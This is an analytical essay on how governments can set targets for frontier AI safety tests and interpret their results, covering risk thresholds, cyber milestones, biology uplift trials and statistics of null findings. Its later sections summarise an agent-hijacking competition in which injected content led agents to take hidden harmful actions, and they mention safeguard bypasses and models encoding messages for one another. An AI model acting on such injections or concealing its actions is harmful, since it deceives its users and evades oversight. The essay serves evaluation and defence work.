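In July, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed for withheld data. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can get, and model providers submit models to run on them. AITE runs every model on the same data and scores it the same way. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so AITE is not yet a test for dangerous abilities. NIST's *FAQs* say that the first phase will accept very few outside tests and models, and that results on these tasks shouldn't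 be expected to carry over to new ones. NIST protects the submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not secret, so AITE would be the wrong place for NNSA's nuclear questions.

Privacy, trade secrets or national security can prevent a government from showing a company its test questions and the company from handing over its model. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to develop methods for such cases with OpenMined, whose PySyft software lets researchers analyse data without seeing it or getting a copy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. These methods could keep a test secret, but they can't make it a good test, and secrecy means fewer people will be able to point out its faults.

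Joint exercises between national institutes can make up for some of this lost scrutiny. In the agent-hijacking study, US and British testers developed attacks together. Two institutes could also explore separately and then exchange their written paths, so that each confirms what the other suspects. This would provide fresh testers with few extra resources. If both run the same version of a test and get different results, they have probably overlooked something in the set-up, such as the number of attempts or the tools the agent had. Matching results are reassuring, but two institutes that use the same proxy task will miss the same things. NIST also mentions joint work by UK AISI and CAISI, and a list of key practices from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, through which national institutes cooperate.

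### Is open exploration worth the cost?

Giving five experts wide access for four weeks is expensive, and a different five might have found different things. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may lack the time and money to do this kind of red teaming on a large scale. A fixed test costs little to rerun, so a finance ministry could reasonably ask why it should pay for a record of odd model behaviour instead.

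Defenders reply that a fixed test can only measure harms that someone has already listed. OpenAI's red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which looks like gibberish to humans. The company then studied whether one model could encode a message for another to decode. A list of bad outputs probably would not have led anyone to that question.

Existing research and accidents in real use can also reveal unlisted risks, so exploration isn't the only way to find them. Economists, for example, were worrying about tacit collusion long before anyone connected a language model to a market. Reading takes less effort than testing, but an accident is a bad way to learn about a pathogen. Exploration is therefore most valuable when the literature doesn't cover a risk and waiting for the first accident would be reckless.

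The complaint about irreproducibility is correct, but it matters much less if nobody treats the log as proof. A government can accept that a second team would have produced a different log, as long as that team can repeat the confirming test. The cost of exploration is a better reason to limit it than to abandon it. For a well-understood risk such as computer intrusion, a few days with each new model may be enough. For agents that act outside their instructions, I expect exploration to take most of the budget at first.

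Governments can't assume that developers will do this work for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve developers' published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve scored between 0% and 10% on committing to look for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, where 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the idea. None scored above 10% on using red-teaming results to update its account of how harm could happen, the step that connects exploring to confirming.

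These scores measure only what developers promise in writing. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, and OpenAI plainly does some, but neither gets credit for work that its framework doesn't promise. The scoring also involves judgement, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write one of the frameworks, for the technology company G42. Still, with twelve scores at 10% or less, there is little to dispute. A developer that explores voluntarily can stop when money or time runs short, and a government that only reruns the developer's listed tests would not notice that the exploration had stopped.

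## How can a test target be set when the dangerous level is unknown?

The energy regulator's confirming test could show that agents punish low bids, but not how much punishment is too much. Setting such a limit is difficult for most risks in this field because there are no past cases of the feared disaster to learn from.

Older industries have more guidance on how much risk to accept. Some have risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

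AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. Governments have also used compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of calculation used in training. The 2023 executive order, for example, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and base their decisions mainly on those capabilities. They would prefer to measure risk directly, but there have been few incidents to learn from.

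Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object that risk estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. The two groups disagree only partly, because Koessler and colleagues also say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. The weak point in the plan of Koessler and colleagues is translating an acceptable level of risk into a capability threshold, which requires an understanding of how the harm would happen that testers often lack. Choosing the acceptable level of risk is also hard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100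 billion, depending on the industry and country.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe AI risks, and 27 countries and the EU said they would identify some too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no authoritative, universally accepted set more than a year later. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described most definitions as qualitative, and pointed out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance because its framework referred only to "severe public safety risks". A government that wants to test a model this year therefore has to choose its own target.

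### Five kinds of target

| Target | Example | What the government has to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Capability milestone | The model takes over a practice network without help | Which task marks the point where real attacks become practical |
| Uplift margin | Novices with the model succeed 20 percentage points more often | What people can do now, and how much improvement matters |
| Effort to defeat safeguards | An expert needs at least 100 hours | How long real attackers would keep trying |
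| Comparison with a reference model | The new model is no more capable than one already on sale | That the older model is safe enough |
| Discovery alone | Testers spend four weeks looking for anything alarming | How to recognise something alarming |

### Milestones and the 32-step network attack

UK AISI has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in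 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

A target based on a milestone must also specify how often the model has to reach it. Suppose a government had decided to act if a model finished a simulated network in more than half of its attempts. The April version, with 3 successes in 10, would have fallen short, and the May version, with 6 in 10, would have triggered action. But 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with about 26% to 88%, so on these figures alone the two versions could be equally good. Other evidence suggests that the May version had improved, since it also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

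The milestone also has to correspond to something in the real world. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the April version could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. A model may therefore be able to attack a small clinic before it can finish the 32 steps, and may finish them before it can attack a large bank.

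A failed test can also mislead. The April version did not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that network. The result is therefore weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Once the best models regularly finish a milestone, testers can no longer use it to tell them apart, so UK AISI is now building networks with active defences.

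### Uplift and the choice of baseline

An uplift target is closer to the harm because it measures what people achieve, not just what the model can do. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

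Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so what 4.7 means depends on how well people did without the model:

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with 4.7 times the odds | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 34% | 24 points |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |

A government that worries about how many more people could succeed should set its margin in percentage points. Koessler and colleagues make the same argument by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A written plan is easier to produce than a working experiment, so a randomised biology trial in a real laboratory is worth paying for.

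The baseline is harder to settle. Koessler and colleagues note that it's often unclear whether the comparison group should have access to today's AI systems. Suppose a government allows each new model to add up to 5 percentage points over its predecessor. Five releases that add 4 points each would all pass, although together they add 20. A baseline fixed at a certain date would show the full increase, but after a few years it would describe a world without AI that no longer exists. Testers can report both comparisons, and the government can set a limit on each.

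### Hours needed to defeat safeguards

In the same trends report, UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's. But some other recent systems were still easy to break, and safeguards were often weaker on topics outside biology. The institute found a way through the safeguards of every system it tested.

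Whether 7 hours is a lot depends on what an attacker gains. If the model would save a misuser 300 hours of work, 7 hours is little to spend, but if it would save 3 hours, few people would bother. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a calculation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and three UK AISI researchers helped write this one. The developer estimates how long people would be willing to spend on causing harm and how likely they would be to succeed, first without the model and then with it. It then factors in the extra time the safeguards make them spend and compares the resulting increase in expected harm with a threshold. The result is an estimate of harm, which is what a decision needs, but it relies partly on expert surveys and can't be more certain than the experts'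 judgements.

Expert hours can also mislead in both directions. A novice would need longer than UK AISI's staff, but as soon as someone publishes a working method, the next person may need only minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep attacking its own safeguards after release and strengthen them, or restrict access, before the estimated risk passes the threshold. A developer can't do this once it has released a model's weights.

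### Comparison with a model already in use

A government may not know which level of capability is dangerous but still know that an existing model has done no visible damage. It can then test whether a new model is more capable than that one. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported in a joint assessment that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. UK AISI also found that two other recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

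The result depends heavily on which model testers choose for comparison. Zhang describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025 on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. It seemed to add little to what those open-weight models already provided, but it offered nearly the same knowledge as the closed model without the safeguards that OpenAI could maintain on its own servers.

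The older model may also be more dangerous than anyone knows, because a plot that takes two years to prepare would not be apparent in the model's first six months on the market. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if the comparison includes what competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

### Discovery without a threshold

When even the type of harm is unclear, a government can set no numeric target and ask testers only to report what they find. This suits tests of agents that act outside their instructions, because a milestone or an uplift margin would require a threat model that doesn't exist yet. The weakness is that a company can describe any finding as interesting but not serious.

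When the dangerous level is unknown, a government can partly address the problem by deciding in advance what will happen after a finding, rather than how bad the finding must be. It might promise that any behaviour two testers independently rate as alarming will get a confirming test within three weeks, and that the developer won't widen access until then. The exercise can then affect when access is widened, even without a known danger threshold.

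Most serious risks need more than one kind of target. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends combining capability tests with studies of who the attackers are and how much damage they could do. For computer intrusion, that could mean pairing a milestone with evidence from real attacks. For biological misuse, a better pair is uplift and the effort needed to get past the safeguards, because a large uplift matters less if almost nobody can get past them.

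### How likely must danger be before a government acts?

Every target with a number in it raises the question of how sure a government must be before it restricts a model. Suppose that restricting it costs C, which includes the benefits that users lose, and prevents a loss of L if the model is dangerous. The government thinks the model is dangerous with probability p. If it restricts the model, it pays C. If it doesn't, it can expect to lose p × L on average. Restricting is cheaper when

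p × L > C, or p > C/L.

With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. A government could be 97% sure that a model is harmless and still be right to restrict it, because the remaining 3% chance of harm is above the threshold.

The formula assumes that the restriction prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, because equally capable models remain available elsewhere, the threshold doubles to 4%.

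Governments rarely know L well, and this matters as much as the tests do. Imagine that before testing, officials put the probability of danger at 1%. The test then gives an alarming result that is four times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. The odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, so the probability is now about 3.9%. What the officials should do still depends on L:

| Estimated loss L (with C = 1) | Threshold C/L | Before the test, at 1% | After the alarming result, at 3.9% |
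|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 8% | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |
| 50 | 2% | Don't restrict | Restrict |
| 200 | 0.5% | Restrict | Restrict |

Only the product of the probability p and the loss L matters, so a fourfold change in either estimate has the same effect. An agency that works hard to improve its tests but only guesses at the loss has therefore divided its effort badly.

When officials can't agree on L, they can use two thresholds. Many industries already treat a risk above an upper threshold as unacceptable and require no further action below a lower one. Between the two, they must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. With the losses in the table, the government would restrict the model above 8% and take no action below 0.5%. In between, it would look for cheaper measures, such as checking users' identities, or pay for a better test.

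### Choosing between a strict and a lenient target

The C/L rule deals with one yes-or-no decision about one model, but a target applies to many models, and the government has to choose it before knowing how dangerous they will be. Suppose there are three candidates: a strict target that triggers restrictions early, a lenient one that triggers them late, and one in between. The total cost of each target includes the cost of needless restrictions and of any harm the target fails to prevent.

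| Target | Low danger (probability 0.70) | Medium danger (0.25) | High danger (0.05) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 4 | 8 | 30 | 6.3 |
| Lenient | 0 | 20 | 100 | 10 |

A target's expected cost is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. For the middle target, this is 0.70 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.3. The other two targets each come to 10, so the middle target has the lowest expected cost.

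The second rule, minimax regret, uses no probabilities. Regret is how much more a target costs than the best target for the actual level of danger. If danger is high, the strict target is best at a cost of 10 and the middle one costs 30, so choosing the middle one gives a regret of 20. Under this rule, the government chooses the target whose largest regret across the possible levels of danger is smallest.

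| Target | Regret if danger is low | If medium | If high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Lenient | 0 | 12 | 90 | 90 |

Minimax regret selects the strict target because it gives the bad outcome full weight however unlikely it is, whereas expected cost weights that outcome by its 5% probability. Minimax regret would still select the strict target if the chance of high danger were one in a million, which is hard to defend when there is good evidence for so low a figure. The rule also depends on uncertain cost estimates. If the middle target cost less than 20 under high danger instead of 30, its largest regret would fall below 10 and both rules would select it.

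### When do the probabilities deserve trust?

Expected cost is the better rule if the probabilities are trustworthy. They are most trustworthy when they come from many similar cases, as in aviation, or from people whose earlier forecasts on similar questions were accurate. Neither source is common for severe AI risks.

A government can still ask experts for estimates in a structured way. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) call it the gold standard for this kind of judgement but note that it takes months of coordination. They examine whether language models could take the experts' place. A government should be careful with that idea when the risk comes from language models.

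*Quantitative AI risk assessment* sets out another approach, which splits a scenario into measurable factors and estimates the risk without AI. Experts then judge how far a model's benchmark results would change each factor, and the combined estimates give the probability of a loss above a certain size. The researchers have built nine such risk models for AI-aided cyberattacks. The method makes every assumption visible, but small differences between experts' estimates multiply. If an attack has five steps and experts give each a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. If they give each step 30%, it succeeds 0.24% of the time. With a threshold of 2%, the first estimate would lead to restrictions on the model and the second would not, although many people would struggle to say whether a step has a 50% or a 30% chance.

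The people who supply the estimates may also want a particular result. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and suggest asking different assessors about different steps so that nobody can easily bias the total.

A government can sometimes choose a target without exact probabilities by checking how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the choice. In the example, if the chance of high danger rises while the ratio between the chances of low and medium danger stays the same, the middle target remains a better choice than the strict one until the chance of high danger reaches about 20%. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 2% or 10% can therefore still agree on the target. If some of them seriously believe it could be 30%, the case for the strict target is much stronger, especially for an open-weight release,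 which nobody can reverse.

### The design basis threat in US nuclear security

Nuclear security offers a precedent for setting a target without a reliable probability. A US nuclear power plant must be able to defend itself against a "design basis threat", an official description of potential attackers, including their training, weapons, vehicles and help from insiders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the general description and keeps the details secret, as the NSA does with its classified threshold for AI models. Mock attackers test the guards in regular exercises.

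The commission can't calculate how many attackers will come, so it consults intelligence and decides what a private security force can reasonably be expected to handle. It has revised the description after events showed it was too narrow. It added vehicle bombs in 1994, the year after the truck bombing of the World Trade Center. After the attacks of September 2001, it strengthened the requirements by order in 2003 and rewrote the regulation in 2007. The new version included cyberattacks, bombs carried by boat and groups attacking from several directions. It left out aircraft attacks, which the commission dealt with separately.

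A target set by judgement can be swayed by outside pressure. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the commission had removed some weapons from its staff's draft after the industry objected. The auditors considered the process generally logical but warned that such changes made it look as if the industry had influenced the commission.

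An AI version could describe a person with a science degree, $30,000 and six months, and testers would ask whether that person could cause serious harm with the model. Such a description is easier to agree on than a probability, and Zhang's six attributes would help fill in the details. But the nuclear description changed mainly after attacks exposed its gaps, and AI testers hope to avoid learning that way. An AI model can also make the attacker more capable, so testers would need to revise the description much more often.

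### Margins for incomplete elicitation

Whatever the target, testers measure only the capabilities they manage to draw out of the model. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would have. In one of the institute's own experiments, two weeks of work on an agent's tools and instructions raised its score on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

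The computing budget can matter even more. Testers measure it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14.

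Such figures can be used to set a margin of safety. Suppose a government considers a model dangerous if it can do eight-hour cyber tasks, but can run tests only at the smaller budget. Since the larger budget multiplied the measured task length by about seven, the government should set the trigger in its smaller test at 8 ÷ 7, or a little over one hour. If it left the trigger at eight hours, it would pass models that can do 14-hour tasks at the larger budget.

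The factor of seven will change, because newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones did. It also doesn't apply to every test. On a set of health questions, every model in the study stopped improving within its usual budget. According to METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, testers can report the score alone where more spending hardly changes it, but they need to account for spending where it keeps improving results. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower limit on what the model can do, and the margin has to cover the capability that the test didn't reach.

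Any margin can lead to unnecessary restrictions. A trigger at one hour will catch some models that would never have reached eight hours on any budget, and C should include what is lost by restricting them.

### Should the target come before the test?

The main reason to set a target before testing is that people find excuses once they see the results. Koessler and colleagues note that companies then have strong incentives to argue that the risk is acceptable. A government that has praised a company or wants to use its model may be tempted to do the same.

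METR (2024) explains that it is harder to design general tests in advance, and to specify what their results will mean, than to fit tasks to the strengths and weaknesses of a particular model. METR expected each new generation of models to reveal new risks and unexpected obstacles to harm, and it offered its protocol only as a cautious early warning. A test whose target is fixed too early may therefore measure something that no longer matters, and it gives developers time to train for it.

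Testers can still choose tasks after they start working with the model, as long as the government has already written down which finding would change its decision. Officials should be able to add a new concern at any time. They should be allowed to relax the target only before they see the results, and they should have to give their reasons in writing.

A provisional target also needs a review date, and recent experience suggests that a year is too long to wait. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. With reviews every three months, it would grow about 1.6-fold between reviews at the second rate, which a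 safety margin can cover. A new version of an existing model should also trigger a review, given how differently the April and May versions of Mythos Preview performed. If the review date passes without a decision, the stricter of the old and proposed targets should apply, so that nobody gains by delaying.

Finally, officials have to decide in advance what they will do if the test is inconclusive. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods. If a target allows only for "dangerous" and "not dangerous", people can dispute how to classify such a result. The government could instead assign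 a probability to the danger that the test could not rule out, and require safeguards if that probability is higher than C/L. With a threshold of 2%, many inconclusive results would lead to safeguards.

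## What can be concluded from finding nothing, or from finding a lot?

To apply the 2% action threshold from the earlier example of costs and losses, a government has to turn each test result into a probability of danger. Bayes' rule does this with three numbers: how likely danger seemed before the test, how often the test flags a dangerous model (its catch rate), and how often it flags a harmless one (its false-alarm rate).

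Take a model that officials think has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a test with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The testers get a null result, meaning that they find no sign of the danger they looked for. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous and 950 harmless. How many dangerous ones pass depends on the catch rate:

| | Catch rate 70% | Catch rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 15 | 25 |
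| Harmless models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 15/870 = 1.7% | 25/880 = 2.8% |

If p is the prior probability of danger, s the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability of danger after a null result is p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If the test's catch rate is above about 65%, the probability falls below the threshold and the government leaves the model alone. If the rate is lower, the government restricts the model. The testers may do the same work and write the same report whether their catch rate is 70% or 50%, and for a new risk nobody knows whether a test's rate is above or below 65%.

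Testers can measure the catch rate for a familiar risk. For example, a security team can hide twenty known flaws in a practice network and count how many another team finds. This method works badly for a new risk, because people can only plant the kinds of flaw they already understand. In the agent-hijacking study, new attacks worked far more often than known ones, which is a reason to avoid optimistic guesses about the catch rate for a new risk.

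Testers can at least report a range, so that officials can see that the test has not settled the question. If testers believe the catch rate is between 30% and 80%, a null result leaves a 3.9% probability of danger at the lower rate and 1.2% at the higher.

### Three hundred attempts without a failure

Some null results include the number of attempts, such as no failures in 300. If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 300 attempts therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, because a model with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once.

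A failure rate just under 1% is still high for a popular product, because it could mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million requests. Testers would need about three million attempts without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one in a million.

The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and that they resemble real use. These assumptions are reasonable if the worry is accidental failures and the testers pick requests at random from real traffic. Attackers instead drop what fails, repeat what works and tell other people about it. A model could refuse 99.99% of all possible harmful requests and still fail nearly every time for someone who has found one that it doesn't refuse.

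Testers often break the independence assumption too. If 300 prompts are rewordings of ten ideas, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of an idea, the exercise amounts to ten attempts and the upper bound is about 26%.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each attempt succeeded or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by researchers mostly at Anthropic, gets more out of a small test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. The paper's measure is the request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will comply with it. If a model refuses a request 999 times and complies once, that probability is 0.1%.

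Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. In the experiments, the highest value rose in a fairly regular way as the number of requests grew. Here is an invented example, in which testers measure the first two rows and forecast the others:

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−4, or 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10^−3, or 0.1% |
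| 10,000 | 10^−2.25, or 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.69, or 2.1% |

Between the first two rows, the size of the exponent fell by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The forecast assumes that it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests. In the paper's terms, the score −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods.

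One test of this method involved requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. That margin is wide, but a count of zero failures alone would have given testers no forecast.

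The method has the same weakness against attackers as the rule of three. Jones and colleagues assumed that test requests and later requests come from the same source, and they did not study people who adapt to the model's answers. Most of their experiments looked for a particular sentence or keyword. A government can therefore use the method for a danger it has not yet seen in a test, but only if someone can describe the danger well enough to recognise it.

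### Estimating what testers have not seen

If testers record the kind of each failure they find, they can also estimate how many kinds they have missed.

The Good-Turing estimate comes from Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, who worked on it as wartime codebreakers. If testers file 200 reports of successful attacks, and 40 kinds of attack appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next report will show a new kind is 40/200, or 20%. This is because 40 of the 200 reports show a kind that doesn't appear in the other 199, and the next report should be in nearly the same position as a report picked at random from the 200.

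An organiser could use this estimate to decide when to stop. If it is 20%, another day of testing will probably turn up something new. If 1,000 reports include only 10 kinds of failure that appeared once, the estimate is 1%, and more of the same testing is hardly worth the money. A different kind of tester could still find more, as a virologist might after joining a team of programmers. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures are, and it depends on what the organisers count as a separate kind. The 139 findings from CAMLIS came without the counts needed to calculate it.

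Capture-recapture estimates the total number of flaws. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. For red teaming, two teams examine the same model separately. Say that team A finds 40 flaws and team B finds 30, with 12 on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all flaws, its own 30 must be 30% of the total, so there are about 100:

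40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams have seen 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, which leaves 42 unseen.

This works only if a flaw that team A finds is no easier than average for team B to find. In practice, both teams try the famous attacks and overlook the same obscure ones. Suppose the model has 200 flaws, but 100 appear only in Telugu, which nobody on either team speaks. The teams still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 12 in common, and the formula still gives a total of 100. They would conclude that they had found 58% of the flaws, when the true figure is 29%.

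Shared sources of ideas have a similar effect. If both teams had read the same article about attacks, the overlap might have been 20 instead of 12. The estimate would then be 60, even though the model is the same. Both errors make the testing look more complete than it is, so officials should treat the result as a minimum unless the teams deliberately searched different areas. Two national institutes could get a better estimate by choosing testers with different languages and professions and agreeing beforehand on what counts as one flaw.

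### A quarter of a million attacks on 13 models

The public agent-hijacking competition in which every model was hijacked at least once shows what much more effort can achieve. The security company Gray Swan ran it in late 2025 and analysed the results with CAISI, UK AISI and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

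To succeed, participants usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking an email about a critical deadline as read, without revealing it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model usually judged the reply.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Claude in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual percentages. CAISI suggests that such comparisons could help people choose a model for an agent.

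A smaller exercise could have missed the weakness in Claude Opus 4.5. At a success rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 300 attempts from the competition would have contained no successes about 22% of the time. The choice of attacks would have mattered even more. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on other models, none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A government that tests a strong model only with attacks that worked on weaker ones may therefore find nothing, mostly because its attacks are old.

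The competition also shows how much can depend on one person. The most widely useful attack presented the situation to the agent as a simulation with a fake control panel. Close variants of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all came from one participant. Without that person, the other 463 participants might have missed it.

As participants made more attempts, their successes against each model rose at a roughly constant rate. They had clearly not run out of ways to succeed, but the steady rate does not show that they kept finding new kinds of attack. They could reuse a method that worked, which may be why some models' totals rose faster for a while. A Good-Turing estimate would require a count of successes by kind of attack.

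Gray Swan had repeated the competition five times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model. Repeating it makes sense because the 2025 percentages describe models that developers have since replaced.

### A null result from a biology laboratory

The planning study in UK AISI's trends report had found that AI help greatly improved written plans for laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to practical work. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

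For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the number of people who completed the three core tasks, which was 4 of the 77 who could use AI models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 who could not (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal.

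This comparison had so few successes that models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it 2.6-fold. The researchers therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Given the upper end of that interval, models from mid-2025 are unlikely to have tripled novices' success on a typical task under these conditions. The trial does not rule out a smaller benefit, and there are signs of one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

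The upper end for the three core tasks together was 2.35. On a baseline of 6.6%, that would mean about nine more successes per 100 novices, so a government with an uplift margin of 5 percentage points couldn't have cleared the models on this evidence.

The trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, plays the same role as the catch rate in Bayes' rule. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If a doubling would be dangerous, then with the same 5% prior and 10% false-alarm rate as before, a null result lowers the probability of danger only to 3.6%.

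The result also applies only to people like the participants. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A trained biologist might get more help from the same model, and so might a novice with a newer one. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which someone planning real misuse would first have to set up. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Officials who cite it as evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe would be claiming far more than it shows.

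Even so, the trial is good evidence that written tests can overstate how much models help in practice. The models did very well on written biology questions, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

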